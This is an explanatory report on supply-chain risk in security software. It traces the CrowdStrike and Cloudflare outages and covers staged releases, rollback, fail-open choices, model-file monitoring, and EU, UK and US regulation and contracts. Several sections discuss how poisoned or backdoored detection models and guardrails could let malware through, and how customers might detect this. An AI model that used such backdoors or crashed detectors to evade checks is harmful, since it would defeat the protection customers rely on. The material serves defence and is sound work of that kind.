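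### How the July 2024 outage happened

CrowdStrike can send out new rules without updating the Falcon program, to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a Falcon version that was almost five months old.

1. In February, Falcon 7.11 added a template for rules about how programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.

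2. Testing missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st position, so Falcon never tried to read that input. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April didn't use it either, and they worked normally.

3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input. A program called the Content Validator checked both. It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs, so it passed them.

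4. CrowdStrike released the file without trying it on a small group of customers first. It already released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, but didn't do this for rules.

5. On customers' machines, Falcon looked for the 21st input, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls the whole machine, so Windows crashed too.

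CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing as they restarted and couldn't download a fix. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

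Microsoft's certification tests could not have caught the fault because they covered each new version of Falcon with the rules that existed at the time, not those CrowdStrike wrote months later. A test with a specific value in every position would have found it, but someone had to think of that test. Releasing the file to a few thousand machines first would have exposed the fault without anyone knowing what to look for.

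### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the code within weeks. It also began testing every new rule and releasing it to successively larger groups of machines, pausing between groups to look for problems. By the following summer, customers could set separate update schedules for test machines and critical systems, or pin the rules to a particular version. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that Falcon can now detect when a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode.

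Microsoft now requires vendors in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for companies that make Windows security products, to release updates in stages and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). The announcement gives no percentages or minimum waiting times, so a vendor could apparently comply with stages of a few minutes.

Microsoft also added quick machine recovery, which can deliver a repair to a PC that won't start. At launch it was on by default only in Windows 11 Home, so companies, which suffered most in 2024, had to turn it on themselves.

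A year after CrowdStrike changed those rules, Cloudflare had a similar accident. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing its input features, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a database change caused many features to appear in the file more than once. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 features, and the software that routes traffic failed.

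Cloudflare (2025) explains that it wanted these updates to spread quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly. Like CrowdStrike, it had been releasing software in stages but not the data the software relied on. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a new system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

### Testing a new model before accepting it

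A new detection model can perform worse than the old one without crashing anything, so a customer needs to test its verdicts before installing it. The vendor's test results aren't enough, because an insider who can alter the model may also be able to alter the test.

The test set should contain harmful items that the vendor has never seen, such as malware from the customer's own investigations or fraud that cardholders reported. If the vendor has the samples, it can train on them, and the model will then do better on the test than on new threats. The set should also include harmless items that matter to the customer, because a false positive on its payroll program could do more damage than dozens on software it doesn't use.

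Keeping these samples private is hard because many security products send suspicious files back to the vendor. The customer can turn this off and run the test on an isolated machine, but then the test won't cover any cloud features. A cloud guardrail receives every prompt the customer tests it with. The customer should therefore keep some samples in reserve and regularly replace those it has used.

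The customer then runs the old and new versions on the same items, with the same settings it uses in practice. Suppose it has 10,000 malicious files and gets these results:

| Type of malware | Files | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Password stealers | 3,000 | 60 | 41 |
| Remote-access tools | 1,000 | 20 | 52 |
| Other | 4,000 | 100 | 85 |
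| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 190 |

The new version misses fewer files overall, but it misses 5.2% of the remote-access tools, up from 2%. A customer who looked only at the total would accept the update, which would benefit an attacker who uses those tools.

Totals can also hide how many verdicts changed. The new version might catch 72 files that the old one missed and miss 62 that the old one caught, which would produce the same fall in misses from 200 to 190. Somebody should examine all 62 new misses. If 36 of them are remote-access tools, the vendor may have adjusted the model to stop flagging the legitimate tools that administrators use. If 36 instead share only an odd sequence of bytes, poisoning is a possible and more worrying explanation.

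Comparing both versions on the same files also removes much of the chance variation that makes a small rise in the miss rate hard to detect from week to week. Even a customer with only a few hundred samples can learn something from a handful of changed verdicts.

The test still can't reveal a backdoor if no test file contains the trigger, and a scan of the weights may miss it too. But the customer can keep the old version after the update and run it on copies of files that the new version has cleared. If an attacker added the backdoor in the latest release, the old version might flag malware that uses it. This check becomes less useful as the old version goes out of date, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same backdoor.

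### Watching what a model does to the computer

A security team can look for hidden code in a model file by watching what the model does to the computer as it loads and runs. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes RE-MOAT, a tool that does this on Linux.

A model needs to do much less than an ordinary program. While loading, it mainly reads its own file and reserves memory, and while making predictions it mostly does arithmetic. This makes suspicious actions easier to detect than in an ordinary program, which may have good reasons to open a network connection or start another program. Models built with the same software library also behave alike, so one short list of permitted actions can cover thousands of them.

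The researchers made separate lists of permitted actions for loading a model and for making predictions. They wrote these by running 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then checked by hand that an attacker couldn't misuse any permitted action. The five lists cover three popular libraries and contain only 27 different entries. RE-MOAT first starts the library, so that its normal start-up activity doesn't cause false alarms. It then records every request the model makes to the operating system and reports any that isn't on the list.

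It caught all 31 test exploits, including four based on a vulnerability that wasn't yet public. The researchers had written no rules for specific attacks and didn't change the lists after creating the exploits.

They then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed all 23 were malicious. This is strong evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but nobody knows how many of the other 77,951 files were malicious. The test covered only loading, and the researchers had already excluded about 12% of the files because they needed extra software.

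Results on a smaller set of 334 models depend on what counts as malicious. With the researchers' own labels, RE-MOAT made no mistakes, while a rival called PickleBall wrongly flagged 73 of 275 harmless models. With the labels from earlier work, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious models. Most of those 21 only printed a message, and the others didn't harm the machine when loaded, so relabelling them as harmless was reasonable. A vendor might still want to know that somebody had hidden working code in a model.

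RE-MOAT's monitoring added at most a few seconds to each stage on a laptop, which is acceptable for checking a model before release. Continuous monitoring on customers' machines would need a faster way to record activity. RE-MOAT also does not protect against code that detects monitoring and stays inactive until later.

The tool does not cover poisoned models. A poisoned model reads a file and returns a score, just as a clean one does, and the operating system cannot detect that the score is wrong.

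Monitoring would also be less useful for a whole malware detector than for the model inside it, because the detector normally reads every file, stops programs and contacts its vendor. A vendor could run the model in a separate process that only calculates scores, and apply the short list of permitted actions to that process.

### Releasing an update in stages

Suppose a vendor with a million customer machines sends each update to 1% of them first, to 10% after a day and to all of them a day later.

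| Problem with the update | When somebody notices | Machines that have received it |
|---|---|---|
| It crashes the machine | Within an hour | 10,000 |
| It blocks an uncommon business program | After 30 hours | 100,000 |
| It contains a dormant backdoor | Months later, if ever | 1,000,000 |

The middle stage helps catch rare faults. A fault that affects one machine in 20,000 has a 39% chance of appearing among the first 10,000 machines, but a 99% chance among 100,000. These figures assume that the vendor chooses the machines at random. A first group of volunteers might contain few hospital computers or old servers, so a fault that affects those would appear later.

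A dormant backdoor passes every stage of a release because it has no visible effect until it is triggered. Lengthening the stages hardly helps, since the attacker can wait until every customer has the update before activating it.

Staged release is more useful against malicious code that acts immediately. With these stages, the October version of LiteLLM would still have been at 1% when a researcher reported it. But an attacker who controls the release process may be able to skip the stages, so the vendor's release credentials alone must not be enough to shorten or skip the waiting period. The software on each customer's machine could enforce the wait, for example by refusing an update until a set time after its entry appeared in a public log.

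### The cost of waiting

Releasing an update in stages delays its protection for customers in the later stages. In the example, 9% of the machines wait one day and 90% wait two, so the average delay across all machines is 1.89 days. If a new attack infects one in every 10,000 unprotected machines a day, the delay causes about 190 extra infections.

A faulty update that crashes every machine it reaches would crash a million machines if the vendor released it to all of them at once, but only 10,000 if the vendor stopped it at the first stage. If an infection does as much harm as a crash, staged release is worthwhile when at least one update in about 5,200 would crash every machine it reaches. For a vendor that releases five updates a day, that is about one such update every three years.

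An infection may well cost ten times as much as a crash. Staged release would then be worthwhile only if disasters happened at least every three and a half months, far more often than any large vendor has them. So for urgent rules, day-long stages could do more harm than good.

Shorter stages change the result. If the vendor waits 15 minutes at 1% and an hour at 10%, the average delay is a little over an hour and causes about five extra infections. Even if each infection does ten times as much harm as a crash, the stages are worthwhile if they prevent one disaster in 11 years. The infection rate is invented, and not every update protects against an active attack, but an hour's delay would do little harm for most plausible rates.

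The vendor also has to react to a faulty update before those stages are complete. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file in 2024, and on this schedule the file would have reached everyone after 75 minutes. If the stages are short, the vendor needs software that counts crashes and stops the release automatically.

Vendors may be tempted to skip a staged release when a fix is urgent. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was rushing to protect its customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It made a change to a security tool that took effect everywhere at once, and 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes.

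A malware vendor can often send urgent rules quickly and release new models slowly. CrowdStrike, for example, ships its machine-learning models with new versions of Falcon, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. Separating rules from models wouldn't work as well for a guardrail that is retrained on each new jailbreak, because the retrained model is the urgent protection.

### Going back to an earlier version

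Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one that worked. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, most of the delay came from finding out what to roll back. An automated test first detected a problem at 11:31 UTC, but engineers didn't focus on restoring an old feature file until 13:37. They had suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. They stopped the new files at 14:24 and had the old one working across the network six minutes later.

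Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one. This fallback would have prevented most of the November outage without anyone having to find the cause. The fallback wouldn't help with a corrupted file that the software can still read.

Rolling back a poisoned model is harder, because the previous version may have learned from the same poisoned data. The vendor must find out when the bad samples arrived and return to a model trained before then, so it needs to keep old models and records of the data used to train each one. If the last clean model is six months old, it will miss many recent threats, and the vendor may have to use signatures to detect them while it trains a replacement.

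An attacker can also abuse rollback by reinstalling an old version with a known weakness. The customer's software should accept an older version only with a fresh, signed instruction from the vendor. This doesn't stop an attacker who can sign such instructions, so customers with critical systems may prefer to approve rollbacks themselves.

### When a detector stops working

If a detector stops returning results, the system around it can let everything through (failing open) or block everything (failing closed). Nobody had chosen between these before Cloudflare's November outage. Customers on its new routing software got error pages. On the old software, every request received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away many real visitors, while sites that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

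Cloudflare has since decided for each product whether to let traffic through when that product fails. If its bot detector has no usable file, old or new, it lets traffic through, because admitting some bots is better than taking the site offline.

A bank might reasonably make a different choice for some payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, blocking everything stops 999 honest payments for every fraud, which makes sense only if the average fraud costs more than delaying those 999 payments. But letting everything through could quickly become expensive, because criminals who learn that the screen is down will send more fraudulent payments. A fallback that holds only large payments to new recipients would avoid both extremes.

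Whether a language model should keep running without its guardrail depends mainly on what the model can do. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours could continue, but an AI agent that can send money should stop or ask a person for approval.

If the system fails open, attackers can try to crash the detector and then send whatever they like. If it fails closed, they can shut down the service by crashing the detector. The customer should treat an unexplained failure as a possible attack and limit how long the system runs without the detector.

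### Limiting what the component can reach

The 2024 fault brought down Windows because part of Falcon runs in the kernel. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft released a platform that lets security products watch and block activity from outside the kernel, in user mode. If a product running there fails, Windows should be able to keep running. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the first version covers files, programs and the registry, where Windows stores its settings.

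Sophos and Bitdefender planned to use the platform in some of their products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to use it in Falcon in early 2027. CrowdStrike says the platform will add to its kernel protection, not replace it. It argued in 2025 that security software still needs kernel access because attackers also operate in the kernel.

Independent experts have raised similar concerns. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in Windows design, told CIO Dive before the platform's release that a kernel driver can stop a program before it does anything, while user-mode software may be notified too late. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, added that malware in user mode has as much power to stop the detector as the detector has to stop it. Microsoft's platform seems to address the first problem by letting products block actions in advance. How well it protects those products from tampering will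 be clearer once more of them use it.

Leaving the kernel mainly limits the damage from crashes. A malicious update to a user-mode product could still read any file that the product can read, including saved passwords. To limit theft, the vendor or customer has to reduce what each part of the product can reach:

- A detection model can run in a process that has no network access and returns only a score.
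- A guardrail classifier can run apart from the gateway that holds the AI providers' keys, so that an altered classifier can't steal them.
- A scanner in a build pipeline can run in its own job, with permission to read the code but without the passwords for publishing it.

The last measure would have greatly reduced what the altered Trivy could steal from customers. None of these limits stops a backdoor from letting malware through, because the backdoor needs no extra privileges to do so.

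### Using a second detector as a check

A second detector can catch malicious files that a backdoor in the first lets through, provided it doesn't have the same backdoor. A bill of materials can help the customer find a detector with different training data, a different base model and a different scanning engine. If the second detector reports suspicious files without blocking them, its false positives won't interrupt anyone's work.

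Even a mediocre second detector could be useful. Suppose an attacker uses a backdoor a dozen times in a year, each time with a malicious file. If the second detector catches only 30% of such files, and catches or misses each one independently, it has a 99% chance of flagging at least one. If the attacker uses the same malware every time, the second detector will probably give the same verdict every time, and the chance falls to about 30%.

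Analysts then have to pick out the important warning from the false ones. A company that scans 100,000 harmless files a day with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would get about 100 false warnings daily, and few companies could investigate them all. Analysts could start with files that are new to the company, have no valid signature or arrived on an important server. They should also look for groups of files that the second detector flags but the main one passes for no obvious reason, since a feature they share might be the trigger.

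## What contracts, regulators and disclosure rules require of vendors

A security vendor decides how carefully to protect its training data, release process and keys, but its customers bear most of the loss if an attacker gets in. Customers can't see inside the vendor's pipeline, so they have trouble telling a careful vendor from a careless one.

Suppose a compromise would cost each of a vendor's 1,000 customers $1 million, and the vendor's contracts limit compensation to $50,000 per customer. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a compromise from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent an average of $5 million a year in customer losses but save the vendor only $250,000 a year in compensation. The vendor would lose money on the safeguard unless a compromise also cost it at least $150 million in lost business.

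### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that connects to a network or another device. Most of its rules start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and include products that were already on the market. A vendor must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines:

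- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report, due 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident

The Act's examples of a severe incident include an attacker getting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates, as happened to cPGuard in November. An incident inside the vendor's own systems counts only if it could compromise products in use (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*).

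The vendor must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. Waiting months, as AOMEI did, would now probably break the law. If a vendor is too slow, the national team can tell users itself. The notice can be private. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that publishing technical details could help other attackers.

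According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a vendor that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The reporting deadlines start once an initial assessment makes the vendor reasonably certain that something reportable has happened, so they will start later for a vendor that monitors its systems badly. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that the reporting platform doesn't record when the vendor became aware of the problem. A regulator would have to work that out from the vendor's own records.

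The EU Cyber Resilience Act classes malware detectors as "important" products. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that from December 2027 their makers will need an outside assessment unless they apply a recognised standard or certification scheme. But the Act doesn't cover software that customers only access remotely, unless it supports a product that the Act does cover. The Act therefore probably covers the cloud part of an endpoint detector but not a standalone cloud guardrail.

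### Rules for suppliers to banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms responsible for reporting incidents. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a bank must report a technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A second report is due within 72 hours and a final one within a month. The bank must also tell its clients if the incident affects their financial interests. DORA sets no such deadline for the supplier, so the bank depends on its contract for timely notice.

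DORA also lets EU authorities supervise technology suppliers they consider critical to finance, a judgment based partly on how hard the suppliers would be to replace. The authorities published their first list in November 2025, using the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The 19 suppliers listed include cloud, data-centre and network companies and makers of technology for finance, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). Supervision involves annual risk analyses and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports a staff of about 30 supervisors, or fewer than two per supplier.

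In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under supervision in July. They must report serious incidents promptly to the regulators and affected financial firms, but the rules set no deadline in hours.

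The oversight covers only services to the financial sector, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. None of the four is a specialist security vendor, though Microsoft makes Defender. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* reports that a committee of MPs had urged the Treasury in January to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

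### Does a weakened model count as an incident?

None of these laws deals specifically with a detection model that has got worse without anyone noticing. The table shows how their general definitions would probably apply once the company knows what has happened.

| Event | Cyber Resilience Act (vendor reports) | DORA (bank reports) | UK regime (designated supplier reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code goes out in an update | Yes | If the effect on the bank is major | If the effect is serious |
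| An intruder plants a backdoor in the model | Probably, even before anyone uses it | If the effect on the bank is major | If the effect is serious |
| The vendor trained on poisoned public samples | Yes, if someone exploits the weakness, and perhaps earlier | If the effect on the bank is major | If the effect is serious |
| The model gets worse without an attack | Probably not | Only if it causes a major incident | Only if it seriously disrupts a service |

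The Cyber Resilience Act is the strictest about planted backdoors because it covers incidents that are "capable of" weakening a product's protection. Under DORA, a bank could reasonably decide that an unused backdoor isn't a major incident.

Under all three laws, no deadline starts until somebody finds the problem.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

NIST, the American standards agency, publishes guidance that is voluntary for private companies. Its guide to supply-chain risk, SP 800-161, recommends identifying critical suppliers and agreeing in advance how they will report a compromise. Its AI Risk Management Framework also recommends contingency plans for failures in third-party AI. SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement for developers of generative AI, recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning and protecting model weights from unauthorised changes.

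This guidance deals with data and models more directly than the EU's reporting rules do, but it sets no deadlines or fines. A customer can make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract.

Banking is a partial exception to the voluntary approach. A rule that US bank regulators introduced in 2022 requires technology suppliers to notify their bank customers as soon as possible if a security incident materially disrupts or degrades a covered service for four hours or more. A corrupted fraud model might count as degrading a service, but the supplier would have to notify customers only after discovering the problem.

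### Useful contract terms

Small customers usually have to accept a vendor's standard contract, while large ones can negotiate. DORA requires EU financial firms to include certain terms, such as audit rights and exit arrangements, in contracts for services that support a critical function.

A contract for a detection model should require the vendor to notify the customer before changing the base model, the scanning engine or the source of its training labels. Any of these changes could introduce a weakness, and the customer needs time to test the new version. Daily rule updates would have to be exempt, because customers would likely start ignoring notices that came every day.

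An audit should cover what customers can't see, such as who can change labels or weights and whether the released model has the same hash as the trained one. A vendor with thousands of customers can't host a separate audit for each, but customers could jointly hire one auditor. Vendors may offer a security certificate instead, which costs less but may not cover the training process.

Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to make sure their suppliers report vulnerabilities early enough for the companies to meet their own legal deadlines. A bank, for example, could require notice within 12 hours of a credible suspicion. If suppliers waited for certainty, customers would have less time to protect themselves, but earlier notice would also bring more false alarms.

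Vendors should keep every model they release, including those they run in the cloud, for several years so that investigators can examine them. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to keep each security update available for at least ten years. But a new detection model may not count as a security update if it doesn't fix a known flaw.

An exit plan should let the customer move its own rules, thresholds and past verdicts to another product, and should keep the old service running during the move. However, no contract can prevent a bank that leaves a shared fraud screen from losing the benefit of other banks' data.

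### Who pays after a failure

The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages, so a customer can win in court and still recover little.

Delta Air Lines is suing CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage, which led it to cancel about 7,000 flights. Delta puts its losses at $550 million, although it saved $50 million on fuel, according to 2LT International News. In the last reported ruling, in May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, without deciding whether CrowdStrike was liable. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports that the case could then move toward discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence, and trial.

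Reports differ on what happened to the other claims. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out allegations of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, while ch-aviation mentions only two withdrawn claims.

The gross-negligence claim matters because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on one computer, as Stempel reported for Reuters. CrowdStrike argues that its contract allowed it to update Delta's systems, and its lawyer expects any damages to be capped at a few million dollars. Damages of $5 million would cover 1% of Delta's net loss.

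The size of the loss is also in dispute. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

A customer would find it harder to sue over a corrupted detection model than over a faulty file like the one that crashed Delta's computers, because Delta knows which file caused the crash and when. A company that was attacked because its detector missed some malware would have to show that somebody had altered the model and that the vendor had been careless. This would be hard to prove because every detector misses some threats. New EU liability rules that treat software as a product take effect on 9 December 2026, but only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under them.

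### Questionnaires and outside scans

Many customers assess a vendor by sending it a security questionnaire. Even honest answers can soon be out of date, as LiteLLM's would have been when it relaxed its release rules in the week of the October attack. Recent release logs would be better evidence than a description of the vendor's release policy.

Some customers also pay for scans of a vendor's internet-facing systems. Black Kite, which sells such assessments, found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026). If that rate is typical, a customer with 30 AI suppliers should expect about ten to have such a vulnerability, which is too many to replace.

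The figure doesn't show how many of these companies an attacker could break into. In May, Black Kite (2026) concluded that only 58 of the more than 48,000 software flaws published in 2025 were a genuine, discoverable and exploitable threat to supply chains. Outside scanners often infer a flaw from the software version a server displays, without confirming that an attack would work.

Another survey, by Orca Security, found at least one known vulnerability at 81.2% of companies running AI packages (Help Net Security, *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched*, 2026). This is much higher than Black Kite's figure, partly because it includes non-critical vulnerabilities. Both surveys suggest that poor patching is common, but neither measures how many vendors have corrupted models.

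An outside scan can't reveal a vendor's training data, labels or weights, or who can approve a release, so a vendor with a perfect score could be training on poisoned samples. Scans can still help find ways into the vendor's network. The cPGuard attacker got in through an internet-facing billing and licensing server, which is the kind of system a scan covers.

### Limits on concentration and repair times

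Under EU and UK finance rules, regulators supervise large suppliers but don't limit how many firms can depend on one. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. A regulator could go further and limit concentration, for example by forbidding any one fraud screen from handling more than half of a country's card payments. Leytes's simulation of contagion among banks lends some support to closer supervision of large vendors, but its assumptions are too uncertain to justify a particular limit.

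A limit on each brand's market share would not account for different brands using the same engine. From December 2027, authorities will be able to ask vendors for their software inventories to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. The inventories could reveal shared engines, but they don't have to list training data.

The main objection is that a limit would force some customers to use a worse detector. Suppose criminals attempt $1 billion of card fraud a year at banks that all use the leading fraud screen. The screen misses 20% of that fraud by value. If half of the payments had to move to a rival that misses 25%, the banks would lose another $25 million a year, plus the cost of switching. Both products might also get worse, because each would be trained on fewer payments.

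A narrower rule might be more worthwhile. It could bar the largest banks from all using the same fraud screen, since they would do the most damage if they failed at the same time, and leave smaller banks free to choose.

Regulators could set and enforce a deadline for fixing vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to fix them "without delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. SecurityBrief UK reports Black Kite's estimate that large enterprises using AI-based scanning average 21 days to fix a vulnerability, compared with 60 days for mid-market vendors, smaller software providers and open-source maintainers. A 30-day limit would therefore be hardest on smaller vendors. If some of them left, the market would become more concentrated.

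A strict deadline could also encourage vendors to release repairs without enough testing, and a vendor may need more than 30 days to rebuild a poisoned model from clean data. It may be better to require vendors to show they can withdraw a bad version and restore an earlier one within hours. A regulator could test this before any attack.

In Black Kite's figures, the smaller suppliers take an average of 197 days to detect a vulnerability and then need 60 days to fix it. Halving the repair time would shorten the total by only 12%.
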